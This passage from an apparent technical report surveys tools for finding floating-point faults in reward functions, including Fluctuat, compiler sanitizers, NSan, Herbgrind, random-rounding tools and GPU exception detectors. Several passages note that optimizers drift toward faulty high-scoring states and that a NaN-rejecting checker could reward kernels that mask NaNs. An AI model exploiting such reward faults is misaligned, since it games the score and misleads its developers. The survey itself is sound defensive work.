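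Take the bounded distance reward 1/(1 + d²), with the target at 1 meter and the gripper at x, somewhere between 0 and 2 meters. A programmer who multiplies out the denominator gets x² − 2x + 2. With plain intervals, x² lies between 0 and 4, and so does 2x. The denominator then ranges from −2 to 6, which includes 0, and the analyzer raises a false alarm. With an affine form, the calculation runs as follows:

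1. Write x = 1 + e, with e between −1 and 1.
2. Then x² = 1 + 2e + e², and 2x = 2 + 2e.
3. The 2e terms cancel, so x² − 2x + 2 = 1 + e².
4. Since e² lies between 0 and 1, the denominator lies between 1 and 2, and the division is safe.

An affine form can't contain e², so the analyzer has to replace it with an expression containing a new unknown. The basic multiplication rule in Goubault and Putot's *Static Analysis of Finite Precision Computations* allows e² to be anything from −1 to 1, which gives a denominator between 0 and 2, so the false alarm remains. *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations* (Goubault and Putot, 2013) uses the fact that a square is never negative to replace e² with 0.5 + 0.5f, where f is the new unknown. This gives the correct range of 1 to 2, which proves that the denominator is never zero.

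Each replacement loses information. To limit this loss, Fluctuat can split an input's range into pieces and analyze them separately. Goubault and Putot test this on the difference between (x − 1)⁴ and the same expression multiplied out, which is exactly 0. For x between 0 and 1, plain intervals give a range of −8 to 8, and affine forms give −1.95 to 1.94. With 1,000 pieces, the bound shrinks to ±0.000002, but the analysis takes 78 seconds.

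### A separate error for each line

Affine forms rely on the rules of ordinary algebra, which don't hold for rounded numbers. Fluctuat therefore applies them to the value that exact arithmetic would give and to the error, defined here as the computed value minus the exact one. Together these bound the computed value. Every operation that rounds adds a new term to the error, and Fluctuat labels this term with the line of code that produced it. Later operations preserve these labels.

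For the timing reward, the first three lines produce these entries:

| Variable | Computed | Exact | Error from line 1 | Error from line 2 | Error from line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `start` | 99,999,997,952 | 99,999,999,999 | −2,047 | 0 | 0 |
| `stop` | 99,999,997,952 | 100,000,000,001 | 0 | −2,049 | 0 |
| `elapsed` | 0 | 2 | +2,047 | −2,049 | 0 |

The subtraction on line 3 adds no error of its own. Fluctuat uses Pat Sterbenz's theorem that subtracting two floating-point numbers is exact if neither is more than twice the other. The subtraction is still a case of catastrophic cancellation, because the errors from lines 1 and 2 are each about a thousand times larger than the exact difference of 2.

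In this run the two errors nearly cancel. If the clock readings can vary, each can be off by up to 4,096 in either direction, so Fluctuat bounds the error in `elapsed` at 8,192. It graphs the size of each error term against its line number. Lines 1 and 2 would have tall bars and line 3 would have none. Bars far larger than the variable's value indicate cancellation in the subtraction, and their line numbers show where to fix it. Storing the clock readings in binary64 would reduce their spacing to about 0.00002 microseconds, while changing the subtraction would not reduce the error.

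If x and y have errors p and q, the error in their product is xq + yp + pq, plus a new term for rounding the result. A small error in one factor can therefore account for most of the product's error if the other factor is large.

Fluctuat treats integers the same way, with the true whole number as the exact value. In one account of Feldt's aircraft simulator, a force rolled over to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, Fluctuat would show this as an error of at least 4.3 billion.

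### A loop that returns 100 instead of 6

Rounding errors can also grow inside a loop without any large cancellation at the end. Goubault and Putot analyze a sequence by Jean-Michel Muller that starts with 11/2 and 61/11 and computes each new value from the last two:

new x = 111 − (1130 − 3000/older x)/last x

In exact arithmetic, the sequence approaches 6. On a computer it approaches 100, whatever the precision. The exact values follow the formula

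xₙ = (6ⁿ⁺¹ + 5ⁿ⁺¹)/(6ⁿ + 5ⁿ)

The recurrence also allows terms in 100ⁿ, which the two exact starting values exclude. Binary arithmetic can't store 61/11 exactly, so a tiny multiple of 100ⁿ enters, and each step makes it about 17 times larger relative to 6ⁿ. In binary64, an initial error near 10⁻¹⁶ outgrows the 6ⁿ term after about 13 steps.

For 100 steps, Fluctuat reports a computed value of 100, an exact value of 5.999... and an error of 94. It traces the error to the line that stores 61/11 and the line that computes the next value. The analysis uses numbers with 500 bits of precision, because error growth over 100 steps uses up about 400 bits, and it takes less than 0.15 seconds. If the number of steps has no limit, Fluctuat can't bound the exact value or the error.

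### When the exact and computed runs take different branches

An `if` can turn a tiny error into a large one. Goubault and Putot call a comparison *unstable* if its result can differ between exact and rounded arithmetic for the same input. Their running example, which behaves like a threshold bonus, adds 2 to x if x is at most 2 and otherwise leaves x unchanged. The exact x lies between 1 and 3, and the stored value is too high by a small amount u.

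1. Write x = 2 + e.
2. The exact run adds the bonus when e ≤ 0.
3. The computed run withholds it when 2 + e + u > 2, that is, when e > −u.
4. The runs disagree when −u < e ≤ 0, and the computed result is then about 2 too low.

Early versions of Fluctuat assumed that both runs always take the same branch. In *Static Analysis of the Accuracy in Control Systems*, Goubault, Putot and colleagues analyze a similar program with u = 0.00001. Fluctuat reported an error of 0.00001 when the true difference could be 2, but it warned that the comparison might be unstable. The 2013 version adds a separate error term for the jump between branches and labels it with the comparison that caused it.

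The change made a large difference for a square-root function based on industrial code. The function uses one formula for inputs below 2 and another for inputs of 2 or more. At 2, the formulas give about 1.4375 and 1.4142, a gap of 0.0233. The old analysis bounded the error at about 0.0005, while the new one gives a correct bound of 0.039.

Suppose the robot arm gets a bonus of 10 when its gripper is within 5 millimeters of a target 3 meters along its rail. In binary32, rounding can shift the gripper's position by about a ten-thousandth of a millimeter. An arm that barely misses the limit may get the bonus, but the error is too small to matter. In bfloat16, rounding can shift the position by almost 8 millimeters, so an arm that stops 7 millimeters past the target gets the bonus because its position rounds to 3 meters.

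In both formats, the maximum error in the reward is about 10, so the designer can't tell the harmless case from the harmful one by the error bound alone and also needs to know how wide the disputed zone is. Goubault and Putot point out that the conditions in steps 2 and 3 also identify the inputs that can cause a disagreement, so these conditions give that width.

Replacing the jump with a slope removes most of the problem. If the bonus falls steadily from 10 at 5 millimeters to 0 at 10 millimeters, a binary32 rounding error changes it by only about 0.0002. Goubault and Putot found the same effect in a function made of connected straight lines, where an input error of 0.00001 caused an output error of at most 0.000036 even though the comparisons were unstable.

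A loop's stopping test is also a branch. In one square-root calculation, the loop stops when two successive estimates are close enough. In binary32 with a limit of 10⁻⁸, rounding can keep the estimates too far apart for the loop to stop, and Goubault and Putot report that this happens for an input of 16.000005. For binary64, Fluctuat proved that the loop always takes six steps when the input is between 16 and 16.1. A grader using the binary32 version would hang on that input rather than return a false reward.

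### The record in aircraft, reactors and spacecraft

Fluctuat's published industrial case studies cover engine and reactor software (Goubault and colleagues), functions modeled on Airbus's flight-control library (Delmas and colleagues), and the safety software of the ATV, a European cargo spacecraft (Bouissou, Conquet and colleagues, *Space Software Validation Using Abstract Interpretation*).

| Code | Output range | Largest possible rounding error |
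|---|---|---|
| Square root for jet-engine control, inputs 0.1 to 20 | 0.316 to 4.48 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Noise filter for reactor protection | 8.33 to 22.5 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Arctangent, all finite binary64 inputs | −1.57 to 1.57 | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Sine from a table, −180 to 180 degrees | −1 to 1 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Acceleration filter for the ATV | −14.1 to 14.1 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Such a bound can take a lot of work to obtain, as with the sine function. The program first shifts every angle into the range from −180 to 180 degrees by computing (x + 180)/360, dropping the fraction and subtracting that many full turns. For an angle just below 180, the quotient should be just below 1, but it can round up to 1. The program then subtracts one full turn too many and gets an angle near −180. Fluctuat flagged a later test for negative angles as unstable. Delmas and colleagues investigated the warning, found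 that the program could read past the end of its table, and added an entry to prevent this.

Their next analysis divided the range of angles into 720 equal pieces. It took four hours and gave an error bound of 0.0175, far too large for a table accurate to 0.0001. Trial runs on sample angles suggested that the true error was around 10⁻¹⁶. The team then split the range exactly at the table's entries and got the bound of 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ in 97 seconds. A large bound from Fluctuat can therefore result from a poor choice of pieces rather than a fault in the program being analyzed.

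The source labels should be read with the same caution. Fluctuat attributed more than 99% of the remaining bound to the line `dx=2*x`, but doubling a binary number is exact unless it overflows, so this line can't cause rounding error here. The analyzer probably applied its general allowance for rounding in a multiplication.

Fluctuat can reduce this uncertainty by searching for inputs that come close to its bounds. For the ATV's filter, it proved that the output never exceeds 14.0754471 and found inputs that reach 14.0754108. The largest rounding error the search produced was 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, so the true maximum error lies between that and the upper bound of 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. The labels showed that the third of the filter's four stages contributed the largest share of the error. For reward code, such a search would give the designer a concrete state to test.

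The ATV's developers had already encountered the kind of fault that Fluctuat detects. The navigation software had a numerical instability that testing did not reveal until the last stage, because the development machine and the flight computer used different precision.

In the engine-control case, the square root algorithm was accurate but too slow. It took at most 6 steps for inputs between 0.1 and 20, but up to 95 over the much wider range that its designers intended. The algorithm has since changed.

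Fluctuat has also handled larger programs. Goubault and Putot report that it analyzed about 10,000 lines of navigation code in 33 seconds, and Bouissou and colleagues used it on 38,246 lines of the ATV's software, though under restrictive assumptions. Fluctuat's developers co-wrote all these studies, and most of the code was control software with simple data structures. Delmas and colleagues note that a compiler can invalidate the analysis by rearranging the program's operations, so Airbus rules out such changes.

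Delmas and colleagues propose using Astrée to find the range of every input across the whole program, then using Fluctuat to check the accuracy of individual functions within those ranges. A reward designer could do the same with a scoring formula.

### Using Fluctuat today

CEA LIST, a French public research institute, has developed Fluctuat since 2001. According to its *FLUCTUAT* page, the institute offers an academic version for C and Ada programs on request.

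Franck Védrine, one of Fluctuat's developers, also wrote *FLDLib*, an open-source alternative for C and C++ that is available on GitHub. It replaces a program's floating-point types with its own, which hold the exact range, the computed range and the error as affine forms, so running the program performs the analysis. A user can take an ordinary test and replace an input such as 3.5 with the range from 3 to 4. The library suits programs of up to tens of thousands of lines, but the user has to mark the code around each unstable branch by hand so that the library can explore both sides. *Abstract Compilation for Verification of Numerical Accuracy Properties* (Jacquemin, Maurica and colleagues, 2019) combines FLDLib with a compiler that rewrites source code for this kind of analysis.

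### Other tools that bound rounding error

Newer tools mostly give up Fluctuat's coverage of whole programs in return for tighter bounds or proofs that other software can check.

| Tool | Code it analyzes | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Functions over real numbers, in a subset of Scala | The compiled program stays within a stated error |
| Daisy, Rosa's successor | Similar functions | An error bound; it can also rearrange formulas and choose precisions |
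| FPTaylor | Single formulas without loops | A tight error bound, with an optional checkable proof |
| Gappa | Short calculations, often with hints from the user | Stated limits on values and errors, with a checkable proof |
| PRECiSA, from NASA | Functions with branches | An error bound that covers unstable branches, with a checkable proof |

With Rosa, the programmer writes a formula as if computers had exact arithmetic and states the largest acceptable error, and the tool then searches for a floating-point format that meets it. *On Sound Compilation of Reals* (Darulova and Kuncak, 2013) demonstrates this on the area of a nearly flat triangle, with an error limit of 10⁻¹¹. In binary64, Rosa rejects the textbook formula, whose error bound is 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹, and accepts a rearranged version with a bound of 8.6 × 10⁻¹². It also checks that the result stays within the limit if exact and rounded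 arithmetic take different branches. A designer of reward code could likewise state how much error in a score is tolerable before choosing a format.

Long programs and loops remain difficult for all these methods. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) instead makes the error bound part of a program's types, the labels that tell a compiler what kind of data each expression holds. The compiler would then report an excessive rounding error before the program runs, just as it would report a text string passed to a square root function.

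## What can numerical sanitizers and runtime checks find before training?

Astrée and Fluctuat analyze a program for every input within declared ranges. *Numerical sanitizers* and other runtime checks take the simpler approach of running the real program and monitoring its arithmetic. They need no declared ranges and report concrete faults, often with the line of code and the values involved, but they find only faults that the tested inputs trigger.

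Three faulty rewards show what each kind of check can find:

- *Hidden NaN.* A robot's reward is the meters it travels per joule, clipped with `max(0.0, min(1.0, x))`. If the robot neither moves nor uses energy, x is 0/0, which is NaN in C++ and NumPy. The clip turns it into 1.
- *Rounding spike.* This is the earlier trading reward, average profit divided by the standard deviation of the balance. For balances of 9,999.90 and 10,000.10, cancellation in binary32 makes the variance 0 instead of 0.01, and the reward is 10,000 instead of 10.
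- *Singular spike.* The robot arm's reward is 1/d, and d is 10⁻⁹ meters. The reward is a billion, which is what the formula specifies.

| Check | Hidden NaN | Rounding spike | Singular spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the final score finite? | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Exception trap | Finds | Misses | Misses |
| Compiler check for division by zero | Finds, if switched on | Misses | Misses |
| Higher-precision copy | Misses | Finds | Misses |
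| Several runs with random rounding | Misses | Usually finds | Misses |
| GPU exception detector | Finds | Misses | Misses |
| Is the final score at most 100? | Misses | Finds | Finds |

Only the limit on the score catches the singular spike, because the arithmetic there is correct and the formula is at fault.

### Exception flags and traps

Instead of only setting a status flag, a processor can trap an exception, which interrupts the program at the faulty instruction. In C on Linux, one line turns on traps for the three serious exceptions:

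```
feenableexcept(FE_INVALID | FE_DIVBYZERO | FE_OVERFLOW);
```

Linux then sends the program a signal called SIGFPE, which ends the program unless the program handles it. The line leaves out "inexact", which most calculations raise, and underflow, which is usually harmless. In the hidden-NaN case, the trap stops the program at 0/0, before the clip runs. The two spikes raise only "inexact", so they don't trigger the trap.

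A trap can miss a NaN that already exists when the calculation starts, such as one read from a file, because ordinary arithmetic raises an exception only for *signaling* NaNs, which are designed to trigger one. *Reactive NaN Repair for Applying Approximate Memory to Numerical Applications* (2018), which uses SIGFPE to repair NaNs caused by memory errors, too broadly describes x86 processors as raising an exception whenever an operand is a NaN. Under IEEE 754, a comparison such as x < 1 raises "invalid" even for a quiet (non-signaling) NaN, so a trap may still stop the program when it clips the value, but compilers don't always choose a comparison instruction that raises this exception.

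The Stable-Baselines3 page on NaNs makes a related mistake when it says that 0/0 returns a signaling NaN. The standard's default is a quiet NaN. In the page's own NumPy examples, after `np.seterr(all="raise")`, dividing 1 by 0 and computing 10¹⁰⁰⁰ both raise errors, but adding 1 to a quiet NaN produces no error or warning.

Without that setting, NumPy only prints a warning, which is easy to overlook in a long log. But `all="raise"` also stops the program on harmless underflows, so a better choice is:

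```
np.seterr(divide="raise", over="raise", invalid="raise")
```

This setting covers only NumPy's own operations. Multiplying two ordinary Python numbers in reward code, such as 1e308 and 10, still gives infinity without a warning.

### Checks that a compiler can add

C and C++ compilers can insert checks that run with the program. Clang's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* offers several, and most programmers turn them on as a group with `-fsanitize=undefined`, but that option leaves out some of the checks that matter most for finding false extreme rewards.

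| Check | What it reports | On by default in the group: Clang | GCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| `float-divide-by-zero` | Floating-point division by zero | No | No |
| `float-cast-overflow` | A conversion to an integer type that can't hold the value | Yes | No |
| `signed-integer-overflow` | An integer result that is too large | Yes | Yes |

Clang leaves floating-point division by zero out of the `-fsanitize=undefined` group because Clang follows IEEE 754, which defines the result as an infinity or a NaN. GCC leaves out both that check and the one for overflow when a floating-point number is converted to an integer. Jonathan Wakely quotes the GCC manual on this in the mailing-list thread *-fsanitize=undefined behavior* (2020). A programmer who turns on the group and gets no reports might wrongly conclude that the code never divides by zero.

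The `float-cast-overflow` check covers only conversions to integers. Converting 10³⁰⁰ from binary64 to binary32 gives infinity, but the check doesn't report it because Clang counts infinity as within the range of binary32. None of the three checks reports an exponential that overflows, the square root of −1 or ∞ − ∞.

The integer checks would still have been useful for a simulator like Feldt's if it had been written in C++ instead of Java. One reports a NaN force when the program converts it to an integer, and the other reports an integer force that overflows. By default, the program prints a report and continues, but `-fno-sanitize-recover` makes it exit, which is safer in a test before training.

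### Checks in machine-learning frameworks

The checks built into machine-learning frameworks look for NaNs only at certain points, so a NaN can appear and vanish between them.

PyTorch's anomaly detection, turned on with `torch.autograd.set_detect_anomaly(True)`, checks for NaNs while PyTorch computes gradients. Most reward code isn't part of that computation, because reinforcement learning doesn't need the gradient of the reward, so anomaly detection doesn't check it.

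JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, has a setting called `jax_debug_nans` that checks the result of each operation for NaNs. For a compiled function, it checks only the outputs, and if it finds a NaN, it reruns the function one operation at a time to find the source. If the function replaces the NaN with an ordinary number before returning, the check misses it. A separate setting, `jax_debug_infs`, checks for infinities.

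VecCheckNan, the wrapper in Stable-Baselines3, checks the actions, observations and rewards that pass between the agent and its environment. It does not flag the clipped reward of 1, but if the NaN came from the robot's position and the agent also receives that position as an observation, the wrapper would catch the NaN there.

### How NSan uses a more precise copy

*NSan* (Courbet, 2021) describes a compiler tool for finding the rounding errors that exception checks miss. The tool gives every floating-point number a *shadow*, a second copy with at least twice as many bits for most formats. Binary32 numbers get binary64 shadows, and binary64 numbers get 128-bit ones.

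1. When a number enters the program, its shadow starts with the same value.
2. Whenever the program adds, multiplies or otherwise combines numbers, it does the same with their shadows.
3. For a standard function such as the cosine, the shadow calculation uses a more precise version of the function.
4. When a function returns a number, passes it to another function or stores it in memory, NSan compares the number with its shadow. It warns if the relative difference exceeds a tolerance, which is 10⁻⁵ by default in Courbet's version.
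5. At each comparison between numbers, NSan repeats the comparison with the shadows and warns if the answer changes.

For the trading reward, the two calculations go as follows:

| Quantity | Binary32 | Shadow in binary64 |
|---|---|---|
| mean(x²) | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000.0099 |
| mean(x)² | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Reward | 10,000 | 10.04 |

NSan warns because the two rewards differ by a factor of about 1,000. The shadow's reward is 10.04 rather than 10 because rounding to binary32 had slightly changed the balances before NSan created their shadows.

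If a program receives the timing reward's clock readings in binary32, both have already been rounded to the same number. NSan's shadow values then give the same false reward as the program, so NSan gives no warning. NSan would also miss the error in Rump's formula, because binary32 and binary64 give the same wrong answer.

The singular spike is a billion in both calculations. The hidden NaN is NaN in both, and both clip it to 1.

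On a sum of a million numbers, NSan made the program 2.3 times slower in binary32 and 17 times slower in binary64. The binary64 slowdown is larger because NSan checks those values with 128-bit arithmetic, which most processors do in software. Courbet also ran NSan on seven larger programs from SPECfp2006, a standard set of benchmarks. With compiler optimizations on, the running times imply slowdowns of roughly 10 to 135 times. Memory use quadruples. At a 135-fold slowdown, a reward function that takes a millisecond would take about 0.14 seconds, which is fast enough for checking thousands of states but too slow for a full training run.

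In the ray tracer POV-Ray, one of the seven programs, NSan found a division by a very small number and a loop that added numbers of very different sizes. The code already guarded the division by requiring the denominator to exceed a small constant. NSan printed 1,182 warnings for POV-Ray and none for two of the other programs.

Some warnings are false alarms. NSan once warned about a subtraction whose error was harmless because the next line replaced any small result with a fixed minimum. A warning can also point to the wrong line. When a simple summation lost accuracy, NSan reported the line that returned the total rather than the line that did the adding.

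NSan is now part of LLVM, the compiler project that includes Clang (LLVM, *NumericalStabilitySanitizer.cpp*). A patch reviewed by Song (2024) added it to Clang for Linux on 64-bit x86 processors.

### How Herbgrind traces an error to its source

Herbgrind works on compiled programs without recompiling them, and its shadow values have 1,000 bits of precision by default. Sanchez-Stern, Panchekha and colleagues (*Finding Root Causes of Floating Point Error*, 2017) designed it to report only errors that affect an output, a comparison or a conversion to an integer.

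Herbgrind looks for the source of the error by measuring how much error each operation would cause if its inputs were as accurate as the format allows. By this measure, the subtraction in the trading reward causes the error. Fluctuat would instead attribute it to the lines that squared the balances, where the rounding happened. Herbgrind's result is more helpful for rewriting the formula, and Fluctuat's for deciding which values need a wider format. Herbgrind also reports the formula that led to the error and the inputs that triggered it, even if the calculation runs through several functions.

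The tool found real faults in three programs:

- *A control loop* added 0.2 to a clock until it reached 10. Rounding left the clock just below 10 after 50 steps, so the loop ran 51 times. In a simulator, an extra step could mean an extra reward.
- *GROMACS*, a program for simulating molecules, lost accuracy through cancellation when four atoms lay almost in a straight line.
- *A linear algebra benchmark* divided by zero because its input included a vector of zeros. Herbgrind reported the resulting NaN as the largest possible error.

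The NaN in the benchmark reached the output. Herbgrind might not report a NaN that clipping had removed, because the final score would no longer contain an error it can measure.

In a suite of 86 small test programs, 30 had significant errors, and for 25 of those Herbgrind identified a cause that another tool could improve. Herbgrind made the programs 574 times slower. The success rate is encouraging because the suite's short formulas resemble many reward functions, but the result covers rounding errors, not formulas that are singular by design.

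### Rounding at random

Verrou, CADNA and Verificarlo test for rounding errors by changing the rounding at random and measuring how much the results vary. They don't need a higher-precision copy of the calculation for comparison.

- *Verrou* runs an existing compiled program and rounds each result up or down at random. The user runs it several times and compares the outputs, as *A Case Study on Numerical Analysis of a Path Computation Algorithm* (2024) describes.
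- *CADNA* carries three randomly rounded versions of each number through a single run. The programmer has to change the number types in the source code.
- *Verificarlo* is a compiler that adds the random changes automatically.

If each inexact result rounds up or down with equal probability, the trading reward's computed variance is −8, 0 or 8. The code replaces −8 with 0, so the reward is about 10,000 with probability 7/8 and about 0.35 with probability 1/8. The correct value of 10 never appears, but the difference between runs exposes the fault. There is still about a 26% chance that ten runs all return about 10,000 and miss it. Random rounding doesn't expose the singular spike, which stays near a billion in every run, or the hidden NaN, which always becomes 1.

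Repeated runs make these tools slow. Courbet measured a slowdown of about 40 times per run for Verificarlo and multiplied it by 1,000 runs to get a total slowdown of 40,000 times. *Fuzzy PyTorch* (Gonzalez-Pepe, Akhaddar and colleagues, 2026) describes ten or more runs as typical, which would bring the total closer to 400 times.

*Fuzzy PyTorch* builds random rounding into PyTorch and runs 5 to 60 times faster than Verrou, but it works only on CPUs. It leaves out PyTorch's exponential and logarithm functions, which many rewards use, because random rounding made their results unreliable, especially for inputs near zero.

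In the same study, the probabilities from a model that detects Parkinson's disease from speech agreed to only about four digits across runs. Accuracy and similar measures agreed to about six, because picking the most likely class hid the instability. Someone testing a reward should therefore compare the raw scores before any clip, threshold or ranking, since these steps can hide instability too.

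*Confidence Intervals for Stochastic Arithmetic* (2018) describes two ways Verrou can locate a fault. It can compare which lines of code two runs executed, since a difference suggests an unstable `if`. It can also turn random rounding on and off for different parts of the program to find which parts change the result.

### Detecting exceptions on GPUs

NVIDIA's GPUs don't set a flag or raise a signal when a floating-point exception occurs (Laguna, 2023), so a detector has to add its own tests to the code. *FPChecker* (2019), the first such tool, adds them when Clang compiles the program. It therefore can't check most fast GPU code, which programmers usually compile with NVIDIA's own compiler or get from closed-source libraries.

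According to LLNL, the US laboratory where FPChecker originated, the tool can also report subtractions that lose many digits and finite results close to overflow, which it calls "latent infinity". The default threshold for subtraction is a loss of at least ten decimal digits, which suits binary64 but not binary32, which holds only about seven. Neither check would detect the singular spike, because 1/d involves no subtraction and a billion is far below the largest binary32 number.

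GPU-FPX avoids FPChecker's limitation by adding its tests to the machine code. After each floating-point instruction, it checks for NaN, infinite or subnormal results and for division by zero. In *Design and Evaluation of GPU-FPX*, Li, Laguna and colleagues (2023) ran it on 151 programs with the inputs supplied and found exceptions in 26, counting two versions of one program separately. In 14 of these, the only exceptions were subnormal numbers, which are often harmless. The paper's table shows NaNs, infinities or divisions by zero in the other 12, but its text gives the number as nine.

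The team examined the serious exceptions in 11 programs, counting the two versions as one. The exceptions needed a repair in five programs and were harmless in two. The team couldn't diagnose the other four without help from experts. In one of the five that needed repairs, a NaN came from a test that had reserved memory for its input without filling it with numbers.

GPU-FPX has a second mode that helps find hidden NaNs by tracking exceptional values and reporting where they disappear. NVIDIA's minimum and maximum instructions don't always pass on a NaN, so clipping a value on a GPU can easily remove one. Li et al. saw a similar case while helping a colleague with a program for solving equations. Changing the input removed the NaNs from the output, but GPU-FPX showed that a library was still dividing by zero and then not using the result, which still concerned the colleague. Checking only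 the output would have missed the division by zero.

More than 60% of the programs ran less than 10 times slower with GPU-FPX. Users can speed it up by checking only some of the calls to each kernel. One program took 70 minutes with full checking and 5 minutes when GPU-FPX checked one call in 256, and GPU-FPX found the same exceptions both times. When it checked one call in 64, it found fewer serious exceptions in three of the 12 programs that had them, but it still found some in all 12.

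Compiler settings can also create exceptions. Turning on NVIDIA's "fast math" option, which replaces subnormal numbers with zero, caused six more divisions by zero in one heart-cell simulation. A test before training should therefore use the same compiler options as the training run.

AMD's GPUs have flags and traps, but the traps are off by default. *FloatGuard* (Miao, Laguna and Rubio-González, 2025) automated their use and found exceptions in 9 of 56 benchmark programs.

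### Following a NaN from start to finish

*FlowFPX* (Allred, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes FloatTracker, a tool for the scientific computing language Julia. It records where a NaN or infinity first appears, where it spreads and where it disappears, which is called a *kill*. In the hidden-NaN case, FloatTracker would log 0/0 as the origin and the comparison inside the clip as the kill. Someone testing a reward function could search the log for kills alone, since these are the points where an error becomes an ordinary number.

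The team tested it on a shallow-water simulation whose time step was too large, which filled parts of the map with NaNs. The log showed that one NaN came from subtracting one infinity from another, and that an infinity had formed when the program squared −1.5 × 10³¹ in binary32. By then the simulation had been producing absurd but finite values for some time, so a range check would have found the problem earlier.

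FloatTracker can also insert NaNs deliberately to test how a program responds. In a widely used Julia library for differential equations, the program detected an inserted NaN and printed a message that it would stop, but then looped forever because the loop could end only when a comparison involving the NaN became true.

### Choosing the test inputs

All these tools can find a fault only if the inputs trigger it. *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, June 2026) compared seven ways of choosing inputs. It ran each method eight times on each of 16 correct GPU kernels and 10 kernels with deliberate bugs modeled on mistakes that language models make. The table shows the share of tests that failed for five of the methods.

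| Inputs | Buggy kernels | Correct kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sizes: 128, 256 and 512 | 64% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes | 71% | 0% |
| Awkward sizes: 1, 3 and 7 | 78% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes, with 5% of numbers replaced by NaN, infinity or 0 | 94% | 73% |
| Mixed sizes, with extreme, tiny and non-finite numbers | 99% | 94% |

The last two methods found the most bugs but also rejected correct kernels in most tests. The checker rejected any output that contained a NaN, even if the reference program returned the same NaN for the same input. Some buggy kernels may have failed for this reason too, so the 99% may overstate how well the method detects bugs. Until the checker accepts NaNs that match the reference, Sarkar recommends using awkward sizes as the standard test and extreme values only for closer inspection.

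Rewarding kernels for passing a checker that rejects every NaN could do further harm, because it would favor kernels that replace NaNs with ordinary numbers. This was already the most common fault among the kernels that Shah and Shrestha tested.

GPU kernels process rows in blocks, and two of the ten planted bugs appeared only when a row didn't fill its last block. Tests with ordinary sizes never exposed either bug, while tests with awkward sizes exposed one every time and the other 62% of the time. A single author planted all ten bugs, so these percentages may not carry over to mistakes in real code.

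Tools can also search for inputs that trigger numerical bugs. In *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection*, Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues (2025) studied 397 reported bugs, 45% of which gave wrong results rather than error messages or slow performance. They then built a tool that generates inputs by repeatedly changing earlier ones. It reported 226 bugs in 186 mathematical functions from four libraries, and developers had confirmed 60 of the bugs.

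Awkward inputs for reward code include a distance of exactly zero, a robot that doesn't move, a group of identical scores and a position far from the origin. A short trial run of the optimizer can find others, because the optimizer moves toward states that score well. With traps on and a limit on the score, the run can stop at the first faulty state it reaches and save it for the slower tools to examine.

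## How well do these tools apply to reward code in Python or on a GPU?

Most reward code is written in Python. Runtime checks can detect errors in a Python program and in the compiled libraries it calls. Astrée and Fluctuat can't, because they analyze only C, C++ or Ada source code. The number format in a line such as `np.linalg.norm(gripper - target)` isn't fixed until the line runs, and a compiled library then does the calculation. Both analyzers are also known mainly for their use on control software for aircraft, reactors and spacecraft, so using them on reward code means extrapolating from a simpler kind of program.

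The simulator is a bigger obstacle than the language. MuJoCo's engine is mostly C code, so Astrée could in principle analyze it. But attempts to prove that simulated positions stay bounded would often fail, because a simulation with too large a time step really can gain energy without limit. It is more feasible to analyze the scoring formula alone, treating the simulator's outputs as its inputs.

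Suppose a drone should hold a steady altitude. The reward code takes two altitude readings in meters and scores their variance:

```
def reward(a, b):
    mean = (a + b) / 2
    var = (a*a + b*b) / 2 - mean*mean
    return 1 / (1 + var)
```

A perfectly steady drone gets a reward of 1. Readings 2 meters apart have a variance of 1 and get 0.5. In exact arithmetic, the reward always lies between 0 and 1. But simulators on GPUs usually return binary32 numbers, and NumPy keeps that format. For readings of 3,000 + 9/4096 and 3,000 + 11/4096 meters, about half a millimeter apart, rounding the squares makes the computed variance −1, so the reward is 1/0, which is infinite.

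### What a proof about source code assumes

A proof about source code holds for the running program only if the compiler and processor do the arithmetic the analyzer assumed. Monniaux collected cases where the arithmetic differed.

Many came from older Intel processors, which calculated in 80-bit registers and rounded a number to 64 bits only when they moved it to memory. If v is 10³⁰⁸, then (v × v)/v should be infinite in binary64, because v × v overflows. Code compiled with GCC at the time returned either infinity or 10³⁰⁸, depending on whether the product stayed in a register. Changing the optimization level or adding a print statement could change the result.

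The same registers could cause a division by zero even when the program checks for it. A program might test that d is not 0 while d is a tiny number in a register. If the processor then moves d to memory, d rounds to 0, and the next line divides by zero even though no line of source code changed d.

Astrée helped to expose one such fault. Monniaux could not get it to confirm that a function adapted from a critical control system always returned an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. Without compiler optimization, the function returned an angle slightly below −180 when given the largest binary64 number below 180, a rounding problem similar to the one Fluctuat flagged in the sine function. In Monniaux's example, a table lookup with that angle returned 2.8 × 10²⁹⁴. Testers had tried 180 and values slightly to either side, but not the floating-point number just below it.

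Registers with extra precision also cause *double rounding*. Rounding 2.349 directly to one decimal gives 2.3. Rounding it to two decimals first gives 2.35, and rounding that to one decimal gives 2.4, because ties go to the even digit. The difference is tiny, but an analyzer's error bounds have to allow for it.

64-bit programs on PCs no longer use these registers by default, but current machine-learning software has a similar effect. PyTorch's compiler can merge several 16-bit operations into one kernel and keep the intermediate results in binary32, while uncompiled PyTorch rounds each result to 16 bits. A guard constant of 10⁻⁸ can therefore stay nonzero in a compiled binary16 program but round to zero in the uncompiled one.

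Four other assumptions matter on current hardware:

- *Separate rounding.* A *fused multiply-add* computes x × y + z with one rounding instead of two. NVIDIA's compiler uses it by default. If a compiler fuses the drone's formula wherever it can, the computed variance for the two readings near 3,000 meters changes from −1 to 0.35, and the reward from infinity to 0.74. The correct reward is almost exactly 1. Astrée's error allowances can cover fusing, because a skipped rounding is just an error of zero.
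- *Order of addition.* By default, Intel's compiler split a sum into two partial sums to run faster, and GPUs may change the order from run to run. A proof for one order may not hold for another. A cruder argument works for all of them: if a sum has 500 terms between −50 and 50, no partial sum can go far beyond 25,000, so it can't overflow even in binary16.
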